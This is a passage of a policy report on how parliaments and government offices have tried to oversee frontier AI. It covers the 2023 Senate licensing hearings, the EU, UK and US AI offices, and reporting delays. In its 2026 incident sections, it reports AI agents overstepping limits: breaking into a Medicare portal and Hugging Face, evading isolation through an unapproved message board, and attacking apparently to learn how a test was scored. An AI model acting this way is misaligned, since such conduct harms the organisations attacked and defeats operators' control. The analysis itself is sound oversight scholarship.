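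After the committee closed, another Lords committee checked what the government had done and published a follow-up report, *AI in the UK: No Room for Complacency*, in December 2020. This kind of follow-up takes few resources and keeps some pressure on ministers, but it does not keep the original members and staff together.

In Germany, the outside experts were full voting members of the commission. Most committees only hear experts as witnesses and write the report without them, so the German design gave specialists much more influence over the text. But the parties had nominated the experts, and the final report, about 800 pages long, included dissenting opinions.

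The commission wanted companies to involve employees and their works councils, the elected bodies that represent staff in German companies, when introducing AI. A 2021 law made it easier for works councils to bring in an outside expert when they have to assess an AI system. The commission may have helped, but the governing parties had already agreed in 2018 to strengthen works councils, so they would probably have passed some kind of law anyway.

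The European Parliament adopted its special committee's report on 3 May 2022 by 495 votes to 34, with 102 abstentions. The members argued that the EU should regulate particular uses of AI according to their risk, instead of regulating the technology itself. The AI Act, which became law in 2024, mostly takes this approach, but the European Commission had already proposed the Act in April 2021, a year before the committee finished.

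The committee's chair, Dragoș Tudorache, who had spent 18 months studying AI for the Parliament, then helped lead its negotiations on the Act. The committee's principle had not dealt well with a single model that people could use for thousands of purposes. After ChatGPT became popular, the negotiators added rules for general-purpose AI models that apply to the models themselves, not just to particular uses. The EU AI Office now enforces these rules.

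Congress created the US National Security Commission on AI in a 2018 defence law. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired it. In 2020 the commissioners called for a national research resource that would give university researchers access to computing power and data. Through a law that took effect in January 2021, Congress set up a task force to plan the resource. The National Science Foundation started a pilot of it in January 2024.

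The commission had some advantages over the other three bodies. Its staff drafted laws that members of Congress could copy and attach to the large defence bill that Congress passes every year. Its advice also suited politicians who were already worried about competition with China. But the commissioners included senior people from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, which sell computing services, so some of these companies could benefit from government programmes that the commission recommended. That does not make the research resource a bad idea, but it raises the risk of capture. Congress could have reduced this risk by choosing fewer commissioners from the industry.

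None of the four bodies spent much time on AGI. The Lords committee concentrated on "narrow" AI, meaning systems that perform particular tasks, and the German commission also dealt mainly with the limited systems that companies and governments were starting to use. The European committee was more interested in competitiveness, jobs and fundamental rights. The American commissioners wrote at length about military AI and China, but their main proposals did not depend on anyone building AGI.

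This choice was reasonable in 2017, when AI systems could do very little outside the tasks they had been trained for, but less so by the end of 2020. In June of that year, OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model that could attempt many tasks without separate training for each one. The German and American bodies were still working at the time, and the European committee had not yet started. A permanent committee might also have missed the importance of GPT-3, but it could have returned to the subject in 2022.

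### How many parliaments are active on AI

The Inter-Parliamentary Union had recorded action on AI by the parliaments of 68 countries by 25 May 2026, fewer than half of the world's national parliaments. It had counted 67 a month earlier, before it added Cyprus, whose parliament had hosted a conference on AI in January and passed a law on deepfakes in March.

The union counts many kinds of activity, including laws, reports, resolutions, inquiries, working groups and policy discussions. It lists Algeria for a committee seminar on AI and cybercrime and for a change to its cybercrime law. It lists Burkina Faso because members of its transitional assembly questioned the government about AI and a digital bill was on the way. Chile, where one chamber has passed a detailed AI bill, counts the same as either. The total is a good sign of how many parliaments have taken some interest in AI, but not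 of how many have made rules that companies must follow.

Some parliaments also have less need to act than others. The EU's AI Act covers much of the subject for its 27 member countries, so a member country might have strong rules even if its own parliament does little. In China, the main rules on generative AI are measures that government agencies issued in 2023, not a law passed by the legislature. The union describes these measures, but China would have them even if its legislature had never discussed AI.

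The entries can also be out of date. The Canadian one still listed the government's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act as under discussion in committee more than a year after the bill died in January 2025. The total also combines work on frontier models with work on deepfakes, schools and government services, which take up much of the list. Australia's public accounts committee, for instance, held an inquiry into how government bodies use AI. In February 2025 it recommended a parliamentary committee dedicated to overseeing AI, about 18 months before Australia's two houses created their joint committee.

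## 2023–2024: calls for a licensing agency and the Senate's closed forums

In May 2023, about six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate subcommittee that the government should create an agency to license the most capable AI models. Several senators from both parties liked the idea, and by September members of Congress had proposed four different bodies. Senate leaders then held nine closed meetings with company executives and other experts, and the House set up a task force. By the end of 2024, Congress had not created a regulator or passed a major AI safety law.

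### What the witnesses asked for

Altman testified on 16 May before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee chaired by Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat. Josh Hawley of Missouri was its senior Republican. Dick Durbin, who chaired the full committee, could not remember large companies ever pleading with senators to regulate them, according to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023).

Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for specific rules. Altman wanted a new agency to license any AI work "above a certain scale of capabilities", with the power to take the licence away. Models would have to pass safety tests before release, including tests of whether they could copy themselves and escape from the developer's computers. Independent experts would audit the results.

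Altman was less sure which models should need a licence. The easiest way to decide was by the computing power that went into a model, although the threshold would have to change as algorithms improved. Altman preferred to define dangerous abilities, and suggested two when a senator pressed for examples: manipulating people's beliefs or behaviour, and helping to create new biological agents. The licences were meant for systems closer to AGI than the models of 2023, so an agency on these terms might have had nothing to license that year.

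Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and AI entrepreneur, wanted a cabinet-level organisation because there were so many risks and so much information to follow. His model was the Food and Drug Administration, which decides whether new medicines can go on sale. A developer would have to show outside scientists that a system's benefits outweighed its harms before releasing it to, say, 100 million people. The agency would monitor the system after release and could order a recall. Marcus also asked for government money for safety research and favoured an international agency.

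Altman and Marcus described different regulators at the hearing, though they seemed to agree. Whether a model needed permission would have depended first on what it could do under Altman's plan, and on how many people would use it under Marcus's. A popular but fairly weak chatbot might therefore have needed approval only under Marcus's plan, while a dangerous model that a company kept for its own staff might have needed a licence only under Altman's.

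Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, testified at a second hearing on 25 July. "There's no doubt that we're going to have to have an agency," he told senators, according to MeriTalk. The official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), shows that he also supported licensing, third-party testing and an international body.

The written testimony, *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023), proposed more detailed rules. Providers would need a licence and would have to register their hardware, software and possibly their largest training runs. A system would have to come off the market immediately if it copied itself, broke into other computers, defamed a real person or helped someone make a biological weapon. Providers would also have to build a way to shut down a system and all its copies,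 and use it if the system started replicating. Russell did not think registration had to be a heavy burden, noting that an American restaurant needs about ten permits to open.

Russell preferred an agency to a single law because an agency would bring AI experts into government and could write new rules without waiting for Congress. He cited the late additions to the EU's AI Act as an example of how quickly a law could fall behind. He also argued that the United States would find it harder to negotiate with other countries if many agencies and committees shared responsibility for AI.

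No government agency could match what companies were spending on AI, but Russell thought recalls would give companies a strong reason to pay for safety research themselves. A company might go out of business if it had to withdraw its product until it could prove the fault would never recur. This depends on the fault appearing before it does irreversible damage and on the regulator noticing it.

The other two witnesses in July were Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. Bengio wanted licences too. Amodei was "agnostic" about whether to create an agency or give existing ones more authority, as long as it happened fast, according to IAPP's *US Senate subcommittee explores AI risks, legislative solutions*. He was more worried that nobody could yet measure the risks well, and that without good measurements any regulator would become a "rubber stamp".

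### Four designs for a new body

Members of Congress put forward four main designs between May and September 2023. Only one was a licensing agency for AI developers.

| Proposal | Scope | What would trigger oversight | Powers | Members and staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework | General-purpose models such as GPT-4, and AI for high-risk uses such as facial recognition | Developing one of these systems | License and audit developers; require testing and incident reports | An independent body with strict conflict-of-interest rules; no size given |
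| Bennet's digital platform commission | Online platforms, including those whose content comes mainly from algorithms | Operating a platform, with extra duties for the most important ones | Write rules, investigate and fine | Five commissioners, with a council of experts and industry members to propose standards |
| Warren–Graham commission | Online platforms, with most attention to competition, privacy and security | Extra duties above thresholds for users and for the owner's sales or market value | Write rules, investigate, fine, and license the largest platforms | Five commissioners, no more than three from one party |
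| Lieu's national AI commission | The government's whole approach to regulating AI | None; companies would have no duties | Recommend policy in three reports over about two years | Twenty members, ten chosen by each party, from computing, civil society, industry, labour and government |

Blumenthal and Hawley's framework was the closest to what Altman and Russell had asked for. A developer would have to manage risks, test models before release and report incidents to keep its licence. But the one-page document did not specify how much computing power or ability would make a model "sophisticated" enough to need a licence, and it included no budget. At the May hearing, Blumenthal had warned that companies would outmanoeuvre even ten new agencies if the agencies lacked money and scientists.

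Senator Michael Bennet of Colorado first proposed a digital platform commission in 2022, before ChatGPT was released, with mainly social media in mind. The 2023 version added wording to cover AI. Peter Welch, who sponsored it with Bennet, argued at the May hearing that Congress could not keep up with technology. He said earlier Congresses had created commissions when railways mistreated farmers and when Wall Street had no rules.

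Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Lindsey Graham, a Republican, were also mainly concerned with companies such as Google, Meta and Amazon. The senators' proposed size thresholds would probably have excluded OpenAI from the licensing rules, because in 2023 it was worth far less than those companies. Graham had sounded much closer to Altman in May, when he said AI developers should need a licence that an agency could revoke, just as no one can build a nuclear power plant without permission from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

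Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, proposed a commission of experts to advise on what to do about AI, including whether the government needed a new office, before a regulator was created. This was reasonable given how little members agreed on, but it would have delayed any new rules by at least a year.

The three bills expired when that Congress ended in January 2025. Blumenthal and Hawley moved on to a bill for a federal testing programme, and newer proposals for an AI department, office or commission have largely replaced the rest.

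### The arguments against a licensing agency

Welch asked the May witnesses what could go wrong with an agency. Marcus named regulatory capture, which critics had also seen in the atomic energy committee. He warned that regulators might appear to act while achieving little, and that the cost of complying might keep out small competitors. Altman wanted the rules to apply to OpenAI, Google and a few other leading companies, but not to start-ups or open-source developers. That would protect most small companies, but one that grew to the licensing threshold would still face a system that its larger rivals had helped to design.

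At the hearing, Kennedy asked whether Altman would be qualified to run the new agency. Altman replied, "I love my current job", but offered to send recommendations for other people. The offer shows how quickly Congress could come to depend on the companies, even for choosing their regulator. It was not improper, and a senator with few technical staff might well need the names.

Hawley thought agencies usually came under the control of the industries they regulated and suggested letting people sue AI companies instead. Marcus replied that lawsuits can take a decade and that nobody knew how existing law applied to problems such as mass misinformation. In July Blumenthal also supported private lawsuits, as a check on an agency that became too friendly with the industry. The two senators' framework included both a licensing body and private lawsuits, which may explain why Hawley supported it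 a few months after criticising agencies in general.

Christina Montgomery of IBM argued that existing agencies could already deal with many uses of AI. IBM wanted Congress to regulate those uses according to their risk rather than regulate the technology itself. Montgomery worried that creating a new agency would delay action on current harms. Senator Chris Coons objected that the existing regulators lacked money and many of the powers they needed, and Montgomery agreed. Later in the hearing, Montgomery accepted that a specialised agency might one day be necessary.

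The economist James Broughel, of the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, made a similar case in *Rules for Robots*. He argued that many AI products fall in areas the government already regulates, and that the right rules for self-driving cars would make little sense for military drones or misleading online content. Relying on existing regulators works well when AI is part of a product such as a car or a medical device, but less well for a general-purpose model. As Senator Mazie Hirono pointed out, the same tool can write a joke or help someone commit election fraud, so it is hard to assign it to one regulator based on its use.

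Broughel also complained that proposals for an AI agency lacked detail and evidence about both the problem and how licensing would solve it. Broughel called existential risk from AI hypothetical but worth evaluating carefully. Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, went further in the *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*, written for one of the closed meetings in December 2023. Omaar compared warnings about "God-like AI" with earlier fears that a particle accelerator in Switzerland might create a black hole and destroy the Earth.

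Omaar did not want senators to ignore the risk, however, and suggested an institute modelled on the search for extraterrestrial life. Its researchers would agree on tests for AGI, watch for any system that passed them and plan what to do next. Companies would take part voluntarily.

The complaint about evidence was fair in 2023. Amodei's main warning that July was that AI might help many more people carry out biological attacks within two or three years. He was extrapolating from systems that could provide such help only incompletely and unreliably. But an institute that waited for AGI could have missed serious problems with less capable systems. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026, it was clear that something had gone wrong, whether or not the agents were AGI. Russell's 2023 list of reasons to take a system off the market had included breaking into other computers.

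### Nine closed forums and a roadmap

Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader, had started work on AI before the first hearing. In May 2023 he met two Republicans, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, and a fellow Democrat, Martin Heinrich, to plan comprehensive legislation, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Lawmakers suggest agency to supervise artificial intelligence* (2023). Heinrich wanted the Senate to act before that Congress ended, but only after senators had learned more about AI and tried it themselves.

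The four senators organised nine "AI Insight Forums" between September and December. More than 60 senators attended the first, on 13 September, along with 22 guests, including Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and several labour and civil rights leaders. All the guests raised their hands when Schumer asked whether government should have a role in regulating AI, but the question didn't specify what that role should be. Later forums covered subjects such as jobs, elections, copyright and national security, and one was about "doomsday scenarios". More than 150 outside experts took part in the series.

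The organisers published their conclusions in May 2024 as a roadmap for the Senate's committees. They wanted the government to spend $32 billion a year on non-defence AI as soon as possible. The figure came from the National Security Commission on AI. They asked the committees to define AGI more clearly, assess how likely and how dangerous it was, and work out when developers should have to test a model before releasing it. The roadmap did not recommend a new agency, and it left Congress to pass individual bills instead of one comprehensive law.

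This returned most of the work to the committees that already shared responsibility for AI. It avoided a fight over jurisdiction, but senators who wanted a licensing agency were hardly closer to getting one than they had been in May 2023.

### Whether the meetings should have been public

Neither journalists nor the public could attend the forums. In June 2023 the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group, and the youth organisation Encode Justice had asked Schumer to open them and publish the briefing materials. "The work of the Congress should be conducted in the open," they wrote. Merve Hickok and Marc Rotenberg of the center returned to the subject in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (2026), as Senate Democrats prepared to retake the majority and debated who should lead them.

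Hickok and Rotenberg argue that the forums gave technology executives extraordinary access to senators while nobody outside could check what the executives told them. They point out that even the 9/11 Commission, which was investigating a matter of national security, held public hearings. They also think secrecy helped defeat the legislation, because journalists and voters did not understand the proposals or why Congress needed to act.

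Schumer had explained the new format in a speech in June 2023. In an ordinary hearing, each senator has about five minutes for questions, often on a different subject from the previous senator's. Schumer thought this was too slow and scattered for such a fast-changing technology. The organisers also wanted people to speak frankly instead of performing for the cameras. They saw the forums as preparation for the committees' public work, not a replacement for it.

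The May hearing partly supports Schumer's complaint. Graham asked Altman how AI could change warfare and gave him one minute to answer. But the hearing also produced a clear public record of what OpenAI and IBM wanted, including where they disagreed, which reporters could later quote. At the first forum, senators could only submit written questions, so most of them had less chance to challenge a witness than in a hearing.

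The forums were only partly secret. Guests spoke to reporters afterwards, and Schumer's office published written statements, such as Omaar's and Russell's from December 2023. Tech Policy Press, an online publication, also recorded who attended and what they discussed. However, the written statements do not show whether anyone asked the guests difficult questions or how they answered. The Senate could have published transcripts a few weeks later, which would have made the discussions somewhat less frank but let other experts correct mistakes.

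Hickok and Rotenberg also criticise the roadmap's content, saying it had little about safeguards and mentioned data centres only once. In an NBC News exit poll in November 2026, 56% of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Public meetings might have alerted senators to this sooner, although far fewer people were worried about data centres in 2023.

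It is harder to show that holding the forums in private caused the bills to fail. Blumenthal and Hawley held their hearings in public and heard fairly specific advice, and their licensing framework failed too. Secrecy may have made it easier for senators to do nothing, because few voters knew what the senators had been told. But judging by the events of late 2024, party politics and a lack of time seem to have mattered more.

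### The House task force and the failure of the 2024 talks

The House started later, in February 2024, when its Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, and its Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, created a task force of 12 members from each party. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a graduate degree in AI, chaired it with Lieu. The task force, which could not report bills to the full House, did much of the work that Lieu had wanted a commission to do, but legislators rather than outside experts wrote its conclusions.

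The task force published its report on 17 December 2024, with 66 findings and 89 recommendations on subjects from farming to national security. Its members favoured small steps and wanted existing agencies to regulate AI in their own sectors, which was close to IBM's position in May 2023. The main bipartisan group in each chamber had now finished its work without recommending a licensing agency. That Congress ended less than three weeks after the report came out, so it was largely left to the next Congress to act on the recommendations.

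Schumer and Johnson had meanwhile been discussing a set of AI bills for the end of the year. According to Axios, Schumer, the Democratic leader, told the Senate that the two had agreed to finish the legislation but that Senate Republicans withdrew after the November election. The Republicans had just won the Senate and the presidency and kept the House, so they could expect to write laws more to their liking a few weeks later.

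Ted Cruz, the incoming chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, was one of a few Republicans who objected to attaching AI measures to must-pass bills. One of these measures was a bill that would have established in law the AI Safety Institute, a government testing body created under President Joe Biden. The bill had support from both parties and from industry, but Cruz saw it as an extension of Biden's approach to regulation. He had earlier tried to replace it with a ten-year moratorium on Biden's AI order and anything similar, but won over no other senators. Young, a Republican sponsor of the bill, said nobody had raised a substantive objection to it.

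Cruz could not win a vote in committee, but by December he could help stop the AI bills without one. So little time was left that supporters had to add their bills to other legislation, and a few determined opponents were enough to prevent that. The Commerce Committee had also postponed its work on AI bills several times that year. If the forums' organisers had published their roadmap in early 2024, there would have been more time for ordinary votes, although agreement would still have been difficult in an election year.

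By then, the senators who had talked about licences in May 2023 were struggling to save the safety institute, a testing office that already existed. Even a successful deal would not have created the agency that Altman, Marcus and Russell had described. The institute could not license a model or order a recall, and its bill would not have given it those powers. Other bills that senators hoped to pass dealt with AI auditing and testing and with sexual deepfakes. Some might have been useful first steps, and several sponsors promised to reintroduce them.

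Support for an agency had been broad but weak. Senators in 2023 agreed that AI needed a regulator, but their ideas ranged from a nuclear-style licensing body to a commission for social media, and their leaders never made them choose. The companies' support was also unreliable. In May 2025, Altman told another Senate committee that requiring developers to get government approval before releasing powerful AI would be disastrous for America's lead in the technology.

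## 2023–2026: government AI offices, and what the incidents of 2026 showed about their powers

In November 2023, while US senators were still holding closed forums on AI, Britain and the United States announced offices to test frontier models. The European Commission created its AI Office in early 2024. The EU office can demand documents from a developer, fine it or take its model off the market. The British and American offices can test only what companies agree to share with them.

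In June and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing broke into an Australian government health portal and then into the AI platform Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in to its platform, and Australia learned of the portal break-in from an email that OpenAI sent almost 12 weeks later, so neither came to light through a government AI office.

### Three offices with different powers

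| | EU AI Office | UK AI Security Institute | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A Commission decision, with powers from the AI Act | No statute of its own; part of a government department | No statute of its own; part of the Commerce Department |
| Staff | More than 125 | More than 100 technical staff | A June 2026 bill would cap its technical experts |
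| Budget | Comes out of the European Commission's budget | Began with £100 million in 2023 | Up to $10 million for fiscal 2026 |
| Access to models | Can demand it | By agreement | By agreement |
| Power to compel or punish | Can demand documents, order a recall and impose fines | None | None |
| Supervision by the legislature | The European Parliament questions the Commission and votes on its budget | Commons committees question ministers and officials | Congress sets its funding and can subpoena officials |

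The AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that might pose a "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses such a risk. Developers must assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. Since 2 August 2026 the office has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also test a model itself or appoint outside experts to do so.

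A scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts advises the office. If the panel suspects that a model poses a specific risk in Europe, it can send the office a formal alert, which can lead to an investigation. The panel therefore has more influence than most advisers, though the office still decides what to do.

The AI Office has two weaknesses. First, it belongs to the Commission, which also wants Europe to have a successful AI industry, so it could face the same conflict of interest as the Atomic Energy Commission. Second, the Act's duties apply to models that companies put on the European market, and it is unclear how far they cover models that a developer uses only internally. Both break-ins in 2026 involved such internal models.

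The AI Security Institute describes itself as a directorate of a government department. Parliament did not create it, so ministers could close it without a vote. The government once promised to put the institute on a statutory footing, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee still described the UK as having no legislative framework for frontier AI.

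The institute has achieved a lot without legal powers. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release. Testers in other countries, including the United States, use its free evaluation software. But its access to models has been unreliable. According to Computer Weekly, MPs were worried in 2024 by reports that the institute could not test some models that companies had agreed to share. In September 2026 the White House asked American companies to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute got its access back after 17 days.

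Parliament supervises the institute mainly by asking questions. On 13 October the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees, then from four AI companies, and finally from the institute and senior officials, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). This order was useful because members could immediately put the former employees' claims to the companies, but they could not check the answers against the companies' own records.

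The American office began as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill to establish the office in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032 and change the office's name again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

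The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thought $20 million was too little for the centre's work. He proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right amount. He also proposed removing a limit on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire, and withdrew that too. The committee's chair, Brian Babin, supported more money but wanted to settle the figure later so the bill could advance.

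A statute would make it harder for a commerce secretary to close the centre or change its purpose, but it would not necessarily give the centre any power over companies. The same committee approved a voluntary programme for tracking flaws in AI systems, so its members probably did not want a regulator.

Congress may soon watch the centre's parent department, Commerce, more closely. Democrats take control of both chambers and their subpoena powers on 3 January 2027. Their House leader, Hakeem Jeffries, has promised to investigate the department's dealings with the chipmaker Nvidia, according to Hendrix and Jackson (2026), in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*. But that investigation would not be about how well the centre tests models.

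### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed that a system of autonomous AI agents had attacked it. Five days later OpenAI said its own models, including one it had not yet released, were responsible. The company had been testing their hacking abilities without the usual safeguards, according to Clyde &amp; Co's *When AI Becomes the Threat Actor* (2026).

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and published its findings in August. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other, but about 1,200 of them had communicated through an unapproved message board. About 700 joined the attack. METR thought they did so mainly to find out how the test was scored.

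Legislators had to ask for information after the incidents. Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions and planned a subcommittee investigation, according to *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders arranged a private briefing for members of Congress, with planned speakers including Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had helped investigate the attack. In Britain, Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, asked the government in *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026) whether voluntary commitments were still enough.

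Britain's AI minister told Parliament in September 2026 that AI agents had recently gone beyond what their operators intended in several cases. Some of these came from OpenAI and Anthropic, and the AI Security Institute, the government's testing office, had reported at least one of its own (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*). Public testing offices can therefore have accidents too, and an office that gets access to more dangerous models will also need people who know how to contain them.

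### The Medicare breach, step by step

The government agency Services Australia runs Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. It then broke into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved both public and non-public data.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs most of what happened next from almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a summary of Guardian reporting, adds when Services Australia contacted the signals directorate and OpenAI.

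| Date (Australian time) | What happened | Time since previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | – |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach | 54 days |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 29 days |
| 11 September | Services Australia's security staff see the email | Almost 36 hours |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability, and the agency tells the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles cyber security | 4 days |
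| 19 September | By this date, the prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute know | 4 days |
| 22 September | Services Australia asks OpenAI for details | 3 days |
| 23 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public | 1 day |

Only OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach until September. Services Australia seems not to have noticed it. OpenAI found it while reviewing billions of earlier training and evaluation runs, a search it began after the Hugging Face attack. Without that attack, the company might have found the breach much later or never. Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, met Sam Altman earlier in September and later said that Altman had not mentioned the breach.

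Australian law does not seem to have required OpenAI to report the breach. The reporting duties in the *Cyber Security Act 2024* concern ransomware, and the agent had not demanded a ransom. OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation and give the agencies a detailed account, but accepted that it should have shared its early findings sooner. It apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

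A legal reporting deadline would have shortened only part of the delay. Britain's proposed rules for operators of essential services require a first notice within 24 hours and a full report within 72 hours, according to the UK government's *Incident reporting* (2025). If a similar rule had applied to OpenAI from 12 August, Australia would have learned of the breach roughly four weeks earlier. But the longest part of the delay, 54 days, came before OpenAI recorded the breach. A reporting law would not have shortened that part unless it also required companies to monitor their agents during training.

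The government had trouble handling the news as well. OpenAI had written to a public inbox that staff checked once a day. Staff treated the message as a report of an ordinary software flaw, so they spent several days confirming it before the prime minister's office heard. PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* called the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also found that the government had designed its own procedures for deliberate attacks, not for an incident like this.

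Parliament could demand records from the government but had much less power over OpenAI. A minister released the emails and texts on 23 November at the request of Senator Fatima Payman. They show what officials knew and what OpenAI told them. OpenAI's logs would show exactly what the agent did, but an Australian committee has little practical means of forcing an American company to produce them.

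The head of an Australian parliamentary inquiry called for the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic to appear, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian AI probe* (2026). White reported in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, spoke to the Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence in early October, alongside Anthropic. Kwon said OpenAI staff could now stop a training run if a model used the internet in a way it was not supposed to.

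No Australian official seems to have had the power to order such a halt. Services Australia could close the hole in its portal, but only OpenAI could stop the agent or others like it. An Australian power to halt training would also have come too late, because the agent had finished before anyone in Canberra knew about it.

Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) describes the early advice that the joint committee sent to Albanese on 12 October. The committee wanted the government to place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. It also wanted companies to give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia. This condition is a clever way for a small country to gain some influence, but companies could avoid it by training elsewhere.

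In November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of the official review, including one to consider mandatory reporting with fixed deadlines. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) pointed out that accepting this recommendation did not create a duty to report. OpenAI had already told the joint committee that it would support such a duty.

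### Investigators who need an invitation

METR is a private organisation with no power to enter an AI company or demand its records, but its inquiries show how much outsiders can learn when a company cooperates. Without its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, the public would probably know much less about how the agents organised themselves.

In November METR published another assessment, of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Anthropic had given METR access to internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and thought most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. In a separate review, METR found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

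Before the assessment came out, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. This may well be true, and publishing the details could have made the problem worse. But readers could not check METR's conclusion themselves, and the company with the most to lose decided what evidence they saw.

A committee like the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy could let a few legislators and their staff read the full version of an assessment like METR's while the public gets a shorter one. The public would then have to trust those few people.

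### Export controls and an unpublished framework

The US government can sometimes stop a company from offering a model, even though its testing centre cannot. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July. The government also persuaded OpenAI to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

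Export-control law mainly governs which foreigners can get American technology. It gave the department a fast way to act, and there may have been good reasons to use it. But it does not specify what tests a frontier model should pass or what its developer must do to return it to the market. A licensing statute could have set both requirements in advance and given the company a clear way to appeal.

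An executive order from the same month called for a "voluntary framework" under which the government would get access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it did not create a licensing requirement. But a company that has just seen a competitor lose two models for almost three weeks might not feel free to refuse a voluntary test.

The White House described the framework in general terms to a few technology companies in August but did not publish it. More than two dozen advocates from the left and right asked for its release, and the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to obtain it, according to LaCasse. The Information reported in early November that the administration was still refusing to release it. The government might have a good reason to keep some of the tests secret, since developers could train their models to pass them, but that reason is weaker for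 hiding who does the testing, how long it takes and what happens if a model fails.

The secrecy also makes the system hard for Congress to supervise, because members who have not seen officials' rules cannot tell whether officials are following them. These decisions can also affect other governments. In September, the White House's request cut off Britain's AI Security Institute from new models, although neither the institute nor the British Parliament had any part in the decision.

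### The case for existing law and voluntary testing

Some officials doubt that AI needs a new regulator with fixed rules. In evidence published by UK Parliament, a government witness argued that "static forms of regulation" might not suit such a fast-changing technology. The witness preferred to build expertise in government first and then regulate quickly where things went wrong. When the business committee asked about AI regulation in September, Narayan (2026) wrote that the government was examining its existing institutions and rules and keeping all options open, but did not promise a bill.

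Voluntary testing has produced useful results. By the time Anthropic announced its Mythos model, the AI Security Institute had already found it much better at hacking than any model the institute had tested before. The UK government warned business leaders about this roughly a week after the announcement. A regulator with legal powers might not have acted any faster. Companies may also speak more openly to a partner than to an inspector who could fine them.

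Existing law covers some of the harm. Breaking into computers is generally a crime, whatever tools someone uses. TechCrunch reported that Australia would investigate whether the Medicare breach had broken the law. California sued OpenAI in November, claiming that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of poor safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. If the state wins, other companies will have a strong financial reason to contain their agents better.

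The damage in Australia also seems to have been limited. OpenAI told Services Australia it had found no evidence that the model had accessed patient records, personal information or passwords. Expensive new rules might be hard to justify for an incident like this on its own.

These are reasonable arguments, especially for keeping a testing office that companies trust. But lawsuits and criminal investigations depend on someone finding out what happened. In the Medicare case, the company that had caused the breach found out, then waited 29 days. Computer crime laws may also be hard to apply when no person intended the break-in. Courts usually act long after the harm, which is a poor fit for a technology whose next failure could be much worse.

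Voluntary access has a similar limit. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee pointed out that it does not guarantee action when the government and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. Cooperation is easiest when both sides want the test and neither expects a bad result. A government needs legal powers mostly in other cases, so the fact that it has rarely needed them so far is only weak evidence that it can do without them.

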